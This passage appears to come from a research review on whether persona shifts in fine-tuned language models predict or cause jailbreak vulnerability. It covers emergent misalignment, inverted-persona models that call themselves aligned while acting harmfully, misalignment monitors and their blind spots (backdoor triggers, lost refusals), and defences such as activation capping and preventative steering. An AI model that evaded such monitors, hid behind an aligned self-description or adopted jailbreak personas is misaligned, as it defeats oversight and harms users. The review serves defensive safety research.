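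An opposing view is that both problems come from the loss of earlier training. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes what a model learned in post-training, so it behaves like the pretrained model again. In one example, the pretrained and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous people, while the ordinary chat version gave it a much lower one.

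Giordani also compared the gradients from training on insecure code with those from training on the same code requested for teaching. They often pointed in opposite directions, which Giordani interprets as the model learning from the apparent intent behind the code. However, Giordani subtracted the mean before comparing them. If that mean covered both datasets, subtracting it removed what the gradients had in common and could have made the rest look opposed. This may explain why Nadaf's results differ, with the two datasets mostly pushing a smaller Qwen model in the same direction.

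The helpful-only model shows that losing refusals is not enough to cause broad misalignment, but it does not refute Giordani's wider claim, because that model had still learned to be a helpful assistant. Training on insecure code might erode this effect of post-training while leaving many refusals in place.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A model's description of itself can also differ from its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets: risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice.

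The researchers asked each model 350 questions about dangerous activities, stereotypes and sensitive social subjects, and took the most harmful of ten answers to each question. They also showed each model pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more.

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice gave harmful answers to 87 to 93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Weckauff and colleagues call these "coherent-persona" models. The models trained on insecure code, security and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, but chose the aligned description every time. The researchers call these "inverted-persona" models.

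In another test, each model saw one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and had to choose the one it would be more likely to write. One of the two answers was harmful and the other harmless. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was clearly harmful. The financial model chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time.

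The same division appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Chose its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% |

The inverted models' self-descriptions did change somewhat. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original Qwen rated itself 0.04 and the inverted models rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41. This change did not show up when the models chose between two descriptions. The content of the descriptions may also have affected their choices. One described a misaligned system that regarded gender equality as unnecessary, and a model that gave dangerous legal advice could reject this description without being wrong about itself.

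Inside the models, the direction that separated harmful from harmless answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated misaligned from aligned self-descriptions. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can therefore change one without changing the other as much. This near-perpendicularity cannot explain the two groups on its own, because the coherent models had it too. The harmful directions also did not divide neatly into two kinds. The medical model's direction was quite similar to those of the security and legal models (0.70 to 0.72), although its self-descriptions were the opposite of theirs.

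Some datasets may teach a model to be openly reckless and others to conceal harm. An assistant that secretly inserts security flaws would have a reason to describe itself as aligned, so an inverted persona could still be a consistent but deceptive character. The study does not test this, and it is unclear whether the legal and security data suggest concealment in the same way.

Either way, these results are hard to reconcile with a single misaligned persona with one set of values and one view of itself. Models can share a tendency to give harmful answers but differ in whether they identify with those answers. Orgad and colleagues found that weights linked to misalignment often worked across different kinds of bad advice. But the three subjects they tested were the ones that produce coherent personas in this study, so their results do not show how much models with coherent personas share with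 inverted ones.

Kabir and Tiganj found similar problems when they asked models about their own refusals. The altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, although they usually complied. The altered Llama models sometimes said they were more compliant than a typical assistant, but so did the original Llama, which refused most harmful requests. Even an accurate self-report may therefore reveal little about what training has changed.

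### Separable does not mean independent

A model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly malicious, and it can become malicious while still refusing many harmful requests. But one change could still make the other more likely. In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, emergent misalignment strengthened features for jailbreak personas and suppressed features related to safety, so a persona shift may also weaken a model's safeguards.

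*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a "compliant" character lowered their refusal rates on StrongREJECT, from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. The compliant direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen (−1 would be exactly opposite).

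Zhong and Li then added the refusal direction back. In Llama, adding it at an early layer left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at two late layers raised the rate to 65.5%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the compliant persona stops this signal from affecting the answer.

Steering damaged Llama's writing as well as its refusals. Of its steered answers, 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and 42.2% bypassed the refusal, so most of the lost refusals did not become useful harmful answers.

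In their main test of the cause, Zhong and Li removed the compliant direction after adding it, which restored refusals to 96.8%. But they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, which largely cancelled the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction there. The result shows that the added vector caused the loss of refusals, but not that a model's ordinary persona controls its refusals in the same way.

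The compliant direction is also an uncertain measure of persona. Zhong and Li found it by contrasting prompts about compliance, using questions such as one asking for facts without warnings or caveats. Like the direction Yong and Bach used, it may mostly represent willingness to answer. Zhong and Li also found directions for evil, callous, hostile and arrogant characters, but tested only how these affected tone and coherence. Counting refusals while steering towards those traits would have been a stronger test of whether character affects refusal.

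Refusals may also affect persona. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, helpful-only versions of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than versions with safety training. They found no such difference with ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o. A model that initially refuses less may write more harmful answers for reinforcement learning to reward. If so, safety training could make a harmful persona harder to acquire without preventing it.

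## Do persona measurements predict which fine-tuned models are vulnerable?

A persona measurement could be useful even if a model's persona does not make it vulnerable. If fine-tuning tends to damage the persona and refusals together, a developer could measure the persona first and run slower, more expensive jailbreak tests only if it had shifted. This would work only if models with larger persona shifts were generally easier to jailbreak, and if the measurement helped predict vulnerability beyond what simpler checks could.

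No published study appears to have tested whether persona measurements predict jailbreak vulnerability across many fine-tuned models. The closest studies use persona measures to predict misalignment, use other measures to predict attack success, or create the personas with prompts instead of fine-tuning.

### What would count as a prediction?

To test whether persona measurements predict vulnerability, researchers would need to measure the persona before running any attack. Su and colleagues found high activation along the evil persona vector during successful jailbreaks, but a measurement taken during an attack cannot predict it. Researchers would also need many models, trained on different datasets, and would have to test the prediction on models they had not used to find the relationship. The persona measure should also predict vulnerability better than simpler measures such as the direct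 compliance rate, the toxicity of the training data or the size of the change in the weights.

A small study could go wrong, as this hypothetical example shows. Six copies of one model have had different training, and the attack never makes a copy refuse a request it would have answered without the attack.

| Training data | Persona shift | Direct compliance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.1 | 2% | 11% |
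| Contracts | 0.2 | 3% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 2% | 10% |
| Poetry | 0.4 | 3% | 9% |
| Customer service | 0.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.0 | 55% | 60% |

The correlation between persona shift and attack success is 0.99 across all six models. Without the last model, the only one trained on harmful data, it is exactly zero, so persona shift does not predict attack success among the five models trained on harmless data. The direct compliance rate and a yes-or-no label for harmful training data also each have a correlation above 0.99 with attack success. The last model is not much more susceptible to the attack, which overturns 5 of its 45 refusals per hundred requests (11%), compared with 6 to 9% for the others.

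A better analysis would compare two equations,

ASR = a + bD + cW

ASR = a + bD + cW + dP,

where D is the direct compliance rate, W is the size of the weight change and P is the persona shift. Researchers would fit both to some of the models and test them on the rest. If the second equation predicted attack success more accurately in the new models, the persona measure would have added something. Pandey and colleagues' study could not support such an analysis, because it had only six datasets and the two harmful ones accounted for most of the differences.

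### Persona vectors predict misalignment

Chen and colleagues, who developed the usual method for finding persona vectors, used the vectors to predict the persona shifts that fine-tuning causes. They predicted whether a model would show a trait but did not predict whether an attack would succeed.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared a persona vector of this kind with several measures that need less compute. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a copy of each, called a checkpoint, every ten training steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers to 72 open questions were misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 were usable.

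Their own monitor measured shifts along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each model, they learned how these shifts related to misalignment on four datasets, then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. The table compares it with monitors based on other measures. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a random dangerous checkpoint a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

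| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Total weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven directions together did best. The evil persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. It ranked checkpoints no better than the total change in activations, which ignores direction. A persona vector can therefore predict misalignment quite well without improving much on a simpler measure.

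The choice of directions mattered. The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with seven concepts such as formality, humour and warmth, and 43.9% when they used seven random directions. They also fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far along the seven trait directions as the dangerous training did, but the monitor flagged less than 1% of the safe checkpoints across the four models.

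### How far does the monitor generalise?

The test on the three new datasets was easier than it seems, because much of it involved distinguishing bad advice from lists of numbers. Two of the datasets contained bad professional or financial advice, much like the bad medical advice used to set up the monitor, and every run on them became dangerous. The third contained number sequences, and no run on it became dangerous. When Nghiem and colleagues set up the monitor on the other three original datasets and tested it on the medical one, it missed 85% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints and all of Qwen's and Gemma's.

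Adding other examples of dangerous training largely solved this problem. A monitor set up with the extreme sports data but without bad advice from professionals missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice datasets. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint at first. After the researchers refitted it using that model's own training runs, it missed 16.4%.

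The monitor also gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four.

None of these results concern jailbreaks. The misalignment score excluded refusals, so a model could refuse much less often without its score changing. Betley and colleagues trained some models to comply with harmful requests. Those models rarely refused but showed little broad misalignment, so a monitor for misalignment could classify them as safe.

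The harmlessness direction might help to detect lost refusals, but it probably measures willingness to comply as well as character, because Nghiem and colleagues found it by contrasting prompts about being safe and responsible with prompts about having no safety constraints. Even if it predicted attack success, researchers would still need to check whether it did so better than asking the model harmful questions.

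Developers could also use persona vectors to screen data before training. They could project a dataset's answers and the model's own answers to the same prompts onto a persona vector, then look for a large difference. This should help find data that teaches malice or flattery, but it would probably miss harmless data that weakens refusals, such as the lists and mathematics problems that He and colleagues selected from Alpaca.

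### Weight changes predict attack success

The study with the most relevant outcome does not measure persona. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, look only at how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They first train reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. For a new model, they find the mixture of reference changes that best matches its own:

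ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N.

ΔW is the new model's weight change, μ_C is the average change from training on harmful compliance, and μ_N is the average change from the two harmless kinds of training. The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), where γ_C and γ_N are the amounts of μ_C and μ_N in the combination that best matches ΔW. For example, if γ_C is 0.6 and γ_N is 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Bao and colleagues calculated this score for 300 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then attacked each checkpoint in four ways, including GCG strings and prompts that another language model wrote and refined. Checkpoints with higher scores were easier to attack, with rank correlations of 0.93 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen, 0.85 for OLMo and 0.72 for Mistral.

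These correlations have the same weakness as the invented example. A third of the training runs taught harmful compliance, a third taught refusal and a third taught ordinary tasks. Differences between the three groups could produce a strong correlation even if the score could not predict which of two models trained on ordinary tasks was easier to jailbreak. The attack success rates also include requests that the models would have answered without an attack. The 300 checkpoints are not independent cases, because they come from 60 training runs, with five from each.

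The score is still a hard baseline for any persona measure to beat, since computing it requires no questions, answers or judge model. It can also detect small amounts of harmful data. It almost perfectly distinguished harmlessly trained models from models for which only 5% of the training examples taught harmful compliance (an AUROC of 0.995), while the size of the weight change did little better than chance (0.605).

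However, the method failed on a kind of harm missing from its reference models. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. The trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time, but the original score usually ranked these models below safe ones (AUROC 0.232). Adding examples of such training to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721. A persona measure might detect a model that has become openly malicious for unanticipated reasons, but it could easily miss one that behaves normally until the trigger appears.

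### Does distance from the Assistant predict harm?

*The Assistant Axis* comes closer to prediction in one respect, because it measures the persona before asking the harmful question. Across 2,750 opening turns, each followed by 440 harmful questions, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52, as described earlier).

Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the Assistant persona, so staying close to it may be better evidence of safety than moving away is of danger. If so, developers screening fine-tuned models could skip some of the more expensive tests on models that had barely moved.

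There are good reasons to doubt that this would work after fine-tuning. All 2,750 openings used the same weights, so the model's ability to refuse was intact and only its role changed. Fine-tuning can damage refusal directly, and a model could then stay near the Assistant while complying with harmful requests. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on Alpaca complied with harmful requests more often afterward, even though its polite, helpful answers are what one would expect from an assistant.

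A persona measurement could also flag a model that still refuses harmful requests. Training a model to write poetry would probably move it away from the Assistant, but Lambert's poetic version of Llama still refused to help find steroids. The role prompts may also have encouraged harm directly, whereas a fine-tuned model receives no such prompt.

A trait direction may not mean the same thing after fine-tuning. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* leaves open whether its map of 53 traits survives fine-tuning. Aneja and colleagues found that many trait directions keep their arrangement, although measurements along a stable direction can still be unstable. Drake and Eberstadt compared the overall shift in activations with a misalignment persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Training on insecure code with a small LoRA adapter moved the model towards the persona (a cosine similarity of 0.17),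 and full fine-tuning moved it away (−0.10). This matched the models' behaviour, since only LoRA made them broadly misaligned. The sign for the instruction-tuned model changed when they repeated the measurement with an independent probe, but LoRA and full fine-tuning stayed in the same order. A developer could therefore use such a measure more safely to compare two models than to decide whether one model had passed a threshold.

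### Personality types and jailbreaks

An older study, *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested jailbreaks on 16 versions of Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned to have a different Myers-Briggs personality type. The Myers-Briggs questionnaire sorts people by four pairs of opposites: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving.

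The models were attacked in three ways, including one that hides requests in a cipher and one that hides them in code. Models with more extraversion, intuition or feeling were easier to jailbreak. For extraversion, the reported increases in attack success were 1.46%, 10.47% and 15.9%. The largest increase was for the attack that already worked best on the ordinary Llama 2 chat model.

The personality measure was very unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 model families with the answer options in different orders and measured agreement with the kappa coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Every value was below 0.5, and many were close to zero. To compensate, they gave each model the questionnaire 30 times and averaged the results, which made the scores more consistent.

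Averaging scores cannot show that they measure the intended trait, and some results suggest they did not. A model trained as an introverted, intuitive type scored 63% for extraversion and 55% for sensing, both the opposite of its training. Another, trained to prefer sensing, scored below 50% for it. The fine-tuning, the questionnaire, or both therefore failed to capture the types properly.

The comparison also has no held-out models, and Zhang and colleagues do not adjust attack success for how often each model answered the same requests without an attack. Each personality had its own training data, so differences in answer style or length might explain the results as well as personality does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extraverted models comply more because extraverts value interaction. But they also found that developers' safety training made models more extraverted in 8 of 11 cases,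 which would be strange if extraversion itself made models unsafe.

### Prompted Big Five traits

The Big Five traits are better established, but experiments on them mostly use prompts. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used lists of adjectives to tell five models to be high, medium or low in each trait. The low-conscientiousness prompt, for example, described the model as extremely lazy, negligent and careless.

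Prompting three models to show low conscientiousness cut their scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. Their general knowledge scores also fell substantially, so they may simply have answered multiple-choice questions carelessly. A prompt combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism gives clearer evidence. It lowered GPT-4.1's score for everyday moral judgement by 26.4 points and Llama 3 70B's by 22.0, while their general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points.

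The study includes no jailbreak tests. Its safety tests cover moral judgement, truthfulness, hazardous knowledge and whether a model changes its answer when challenged. A model that answers an ethics question incorrectly may still refuse to help with a crime. The hazardous knowledge test is particularly hard to interpret, because a lower score means either that the model has less knowledge of dangerous subjects or that its answers don't reflect the knowledge it has.

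Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested jailbreaks on seven open models. They prepared attacks on each model in its default state, then reused them after giving the model a system prompt for one of the Big Five traits. Without an attack, the models answered none of the harmful requests under any prompt, so any change in attack success reflected a change in susceptibility to jailbreaks rather than in direct compliance.

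At least one personality prompt made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 model-attack combinations. The table shows success rates for LAA, an attack that uses the probabilities a model gives to its next words. Each rate is based on 50 requests.

| | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
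| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Personality prompts can clearly change susceptibility to jailbreaks, but no trait has a consistent effect. Prompting for conscientiousness raised one attack's success rate by 56 points on the smaller Llama 2 model but had no effect on the larger one. On the smaller model, it raised the success rate of a second attack by only 4 points and did not raise that of a third. Prompting for extraversion, which Zhang and colleagues linked to vulnerability, cut the success rate on Llama 3.1 from 90% to 38%.

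The wording of a prompt also affected attack success. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt for Llama 2 13B. The five traits kept the same order of average attack success, which suggests that their meaning had some effect. But the original agreeable prompt had reduced attack success from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to an average of 18.4%. A prediction that agreeable models are safer would therefore have been wrong on average for the paraphrases, even though the model and attack were the same.

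Some of these effects may have little to do with character. Park and colleagues tuned the attacks to the models' default state, so any new system prompt could disrupt an attack or help it by chance. Ordinary job prompts had similarly large effects on Llama 2 13B, where a philosophy tutor prompt raised attack success by 50 points and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10.

### Signals closer to refusal

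Park and colleagues found a better predictor in the activations of Llama 2 13B. They recorded these just before the model answered each attack, then trained a simple classifier to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The activations' average position along the classifier's direction correlated with attack success at 0.94 across the default state and the five personality prompts. For the same direction on 15 new role prompts, the correlation fell to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation in attack success.

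This measure depends on the attacks, because the researchers used attack results to find the direction and measured activations with the attack already in the prompt. It also tracks refusal rather than personality. The result suggests that a measure closely tied to refusal may work better than a personality score, but it comes from only one model and one attack.

Evidence from fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues also applied their harmfulness probes during 40 LoRA runs, 22 of which ended with weakened refusals. In those runs, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer had halved after 25 steps (200 examples) and ended at 45% of its original level. Harmful compliance rose later. The probes gave earlier warning of direct compliance than Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor gave of misalignment, but nobody has compared the two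 monitors on the same models.

### How many models would a test need?

A proper test would need more models than most of these studies trained. If the true correlation between persona shift and attack success were 0.4, researchers would need about 47 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Checkpoints from one training run would not count as independent, nor would models trained on the same data.

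Chance differences between training runs make vulnerability harder to predict. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 models with 1 billion parameters, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training runs per pretraining run. They tested every model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often a model failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and post-training runs that differed only in the order of the examples for the remaining 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the dataset's share is 12 to 70%.

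Most fine-tuning experiments start from a single pretrained model. This removes much of this variation but also limits how far the results apply. A persona measure that worked on versions of one Llama model might fail on another. The choice of attack also limits how far results apply. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates and found that the best template for a given model remained the best in only 27% of comparisons after a new pretraining run, against 67% after a new post-training run. Researchers who used one attack could therefore mistake a weakness to that template for a general loss of resistance.

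## Does holding the persona steady make a model harder to jailbreak?

If a persona shift makes a model easier to jailbreak, preventing or reversing the shift should make it harder to jailbreak. Experiments that try this are the best available test of whether the shift causes the vulnerability. Researchers have tried to hold the persona steady by intervening while the model answers, by intervening during fine-tuning, and by training the model further on statements about personality. The results can still be misleading if the intervention strengthens refusals directly, or if the attacks used to test it depend on persona more than most jailbreaks do.

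### Steering towards the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* tested steering against 1,100 jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues' collection. Each one pairs a question with a system prompt describing a character likely to comply. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreaks. When the researchers asked the same questions without the character, the rate was between 0.5% and 4.5%.

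The researchers then steered the models along the Assistant Axis at a middle layer. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers significantly rarer. Steering away made them slightly more common, until the answers began to lose quality.

Most of the steered answers were not refusals. For example, one prompt cast Llama 3.3 70B as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. The unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered one suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

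However, as in Shah and colleagues' tests, some of the questions draw harmful answers only when the model stays in character. One prompt describes a business owner known for tax evasion, then asks for ways to reduce overhead costs. Qwen 3 32B recommended shell companies when unsteered and better supplier contracts when steered. A model that ignores the role will answer such a question harmlessly even if it has no safeguards. The experiment shows that the axis affects whether a model plays a harmful character, but it is weaker evidence that the axis protects refusals. A cleaner test would be to steer a model away from the Assistant without giving it a role, then ask it plainly harmful questions.

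### How activation capping works

Constant steering changes every answer and may make a model less capable. Activation capping intervenes only when an activation's projection onto the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where h is the activation and v is the axis. Despite the name, this sets a minimum.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the threshold τ is 3. An activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2, which is 0.8 below the threshold. The formula adds 0.8v, giving (1.48, 2.64), whose projection is exactly 3. An activation of (3, 3) has a projection of 4.2, so the formula doesn't change it. If v had a different length, the corrected projection would not equal the threshold.

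To choose τ, the researchers measured projections for 912,000 answers, some in the default character and some in other roles. They tried thresholds at four points in this distribution, and the 25th percentile gave the best balance of safety and capability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the network.

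### What capping achieved

According to *The Assistant Axis*, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's own summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that harmful answers fell from 83% to 41% for Qwen and from 65% to 33% for Llama, which fits the lower figure.

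By either estimate, many attacks still worked. The benefit may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds based on results from these same jailbreaks and capability tests. They checked the chosen settings on several long conversations, but apparently not on a new set of jailbreaks.

In one of those conversations, a prompt told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Without capping, the model answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations gradually returned to the Assistant's normal range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs. The return of the persona may not be the only reason for these refusals, because the ordinary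 questions had also put more text between the jailbreak and the passport request. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives, so a model can apparently play a character while keeping the Assistant's judgement.

All 1,100 jailbreaks work by changing the model's character, so they are the kind that capping is most likely to stop. Tests on them cannot show whether capping would also stop jailbreaks that use nonsense strings or ciphers.

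These experiments used the developers' chat models without further fine-tuning. Capping would do nothing for a fine-tuned model that had lost its refusals but stayed close to the Assistant, because its projections would already be above the threshold. *The Assistant Axis* also acknowledges that part of the persona may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering towards honesty also works on models that narrow fine-tuning has made broadly misaligned. But that result concerns misaligned behaviour, and a model can lose its misalignment without becoming harder to jailbreak.

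### Adding a trait to keep it out

Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to stop fine-tuning from shifting a persona. In preventative steering, the experimenter pushes the model toward an unwanted trait, such as malice, by adding the vector for that trait throughout training. The experimenter then removes the vector before anyone uses the model.

The reasoning is that fine-tuning on malicious answers must change the weights until such answers become probable. If the vector αv already pushes the activations in that direction, the weights need to change less, and removing the vector after training also removes most of the malice.

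In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this account by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. They compared the "evil" vector with the direction in which each training example would push the model's activations. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.0122, a slight push towards evil, without the defence to −0.0214, a push away from evil, when the vector was added at strength 2.

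The change of sign follows from how the loss L depends on the strength α:

dL/dα = Σ ∇L·v,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at each token, and the sum runs over all the tokens. While adding more of the vector lowers the loss, the data call for more malice than the model has, and training supplies the rest. Beyond the point where the loss is lowest, the vector supplies too much and training pushes back. The average loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, so a strength of 2 had overshot. The common explanation that the vector simply accounts for the malice in the data is therefore incomplete, since the defence kept improving at strengths that made the data harder to predict.

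Grant and colleagues also changed the direction of the push. When they forced it away from evil, one pass through the malicious data produced an evil score of 0.5 out of 100, compared with 90.0 in ordinary training. When they forced it towards evil, even normal data produced a score of 97.7, although the answers became much less coherent. The direction of the push can therefore cause or prevent the trait. But removing this part of the push from preventative steering only weakened the defence, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, so the method must also work in some other way.

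### How well it works, and what it costs

On moderately malicious data, preventative steering reduced the evil score from 34.3 to 1.3. On the most malicious data, a steering strength of 2 reduced it from 91.7 to 33.3, and a strength of 9 reduced it to 2.8. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the trait in place, so the protection depends on the vector's direction.

The method can also work on a model that has already shifted. When Grant and colleagues further trained a strongly malicious model on malicious data, its evil score ended up 61 points lower with the vector added than without it. By contrast, Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from a bad persona during training made the persona stronger. In both cases, the weights seem to have moved in the opposite direction to the steering.

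The defence can also block harmless lessons in the same data. Grant and colleagues tested this with a version of the malicious data in which every answer was in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. The undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% under preventative steering at strength 2. Stronger settings almost completely blocked both the malice and the capitals. A company using the method might therefore fail to teach the model part of the skill it wanted.

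The defence was also much weaker for some traits and models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it only reduced the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0, and on Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was still 55.8 with the defence in place.

A developer who checked only the persona vector might wrongly conclude that preventative steering had made the model kinder. After steering, the model's activations lay further from the evil end of the vector than the original model's did, but its answers to open questions were still noticeably malicious after training on the worst data.

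### Do the refusals come back?

Grant and colleagues measured traits, not jailbreaks. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, note that earlier tests supporting the method checked whether models kept their general knowledge, not whether they kept their refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinating answers, with and without the matching vector, and then gave them HarmBench's harmful requests. They report an attack success rate but name no attack, so it probably measures how often the models complied with the requests as written. The table compares training without the vector to training with it at the highest strength, 3. Without the vector, the models' trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

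| Training data and model | Compliance without vector | Compliance with vector | Trait score with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

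The two Llama results are evidence against the idea that the trait itself weakens refusals. Preventative steering against hallucination barely reduced the trait, but it cut compliance with harmful requests by nearly two-thirds. When the trait was sycophancy, steering removed most of it, but compliance rose slightly. In the hallucination experiments, most of the improvement in refusals came at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination.

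One possible reason is that the hallucination vector may also partly represent answering a question rather than declining it. Researchers find the vector by contrasting answers that invent facts with answers that avoid doing so, often by admitting ignorance. If the vector does represent both, adding it during training would make the model less likely to learn to answer everything, which would protect its refusals even if it still invented facts.

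These figures also bear on Su and colleagues' experiment, in which hallucinating models were easier to jailbreak than sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues found the same order in two of the same base models, apparently without using any attack. Much of the difference that Su and colleagues observed may therefore have come from models that would have complied without a jailbreak, though the two teams used different training data and different requests.

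Results sometimes differed across the safety benchmarks. In the larger Qwen model, preventative steering against sycophancy left HarmBench compliance unchanged and lowered the StrongREJECT score from 67% to 61%, but raised compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest from 42% to 59%. Steering against hallucination brought HarmBench compliance close to zero in both Qwen models, but they still answered between a quarter and two-fifths of XSTest's unsafe requests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes after sycophancy training may be noise, but the falls of 39 to 85 percentage points after hallucination training are too large to dismiss as noise.

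A defence that works on plain requests may also fail under a prompt that cues the old persona. Nadaf tested a model that had been protected from emergent misalignment and found that a trigger prompt pushed its tendency to give misaligned answers back above the threshold for misalignment. This was a single test at one setting, but a role-play jailbreak is this kind of prompt, so tests of preventative steering should include one.

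### Training against disturbed activations

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by finding inputs that make it fail, then training it to respond correctly to them. Searching for harmful prompts is slow. Latent adversarial training, or LAT, instead disturbs the model's activations directly. In simplified form, it solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y).

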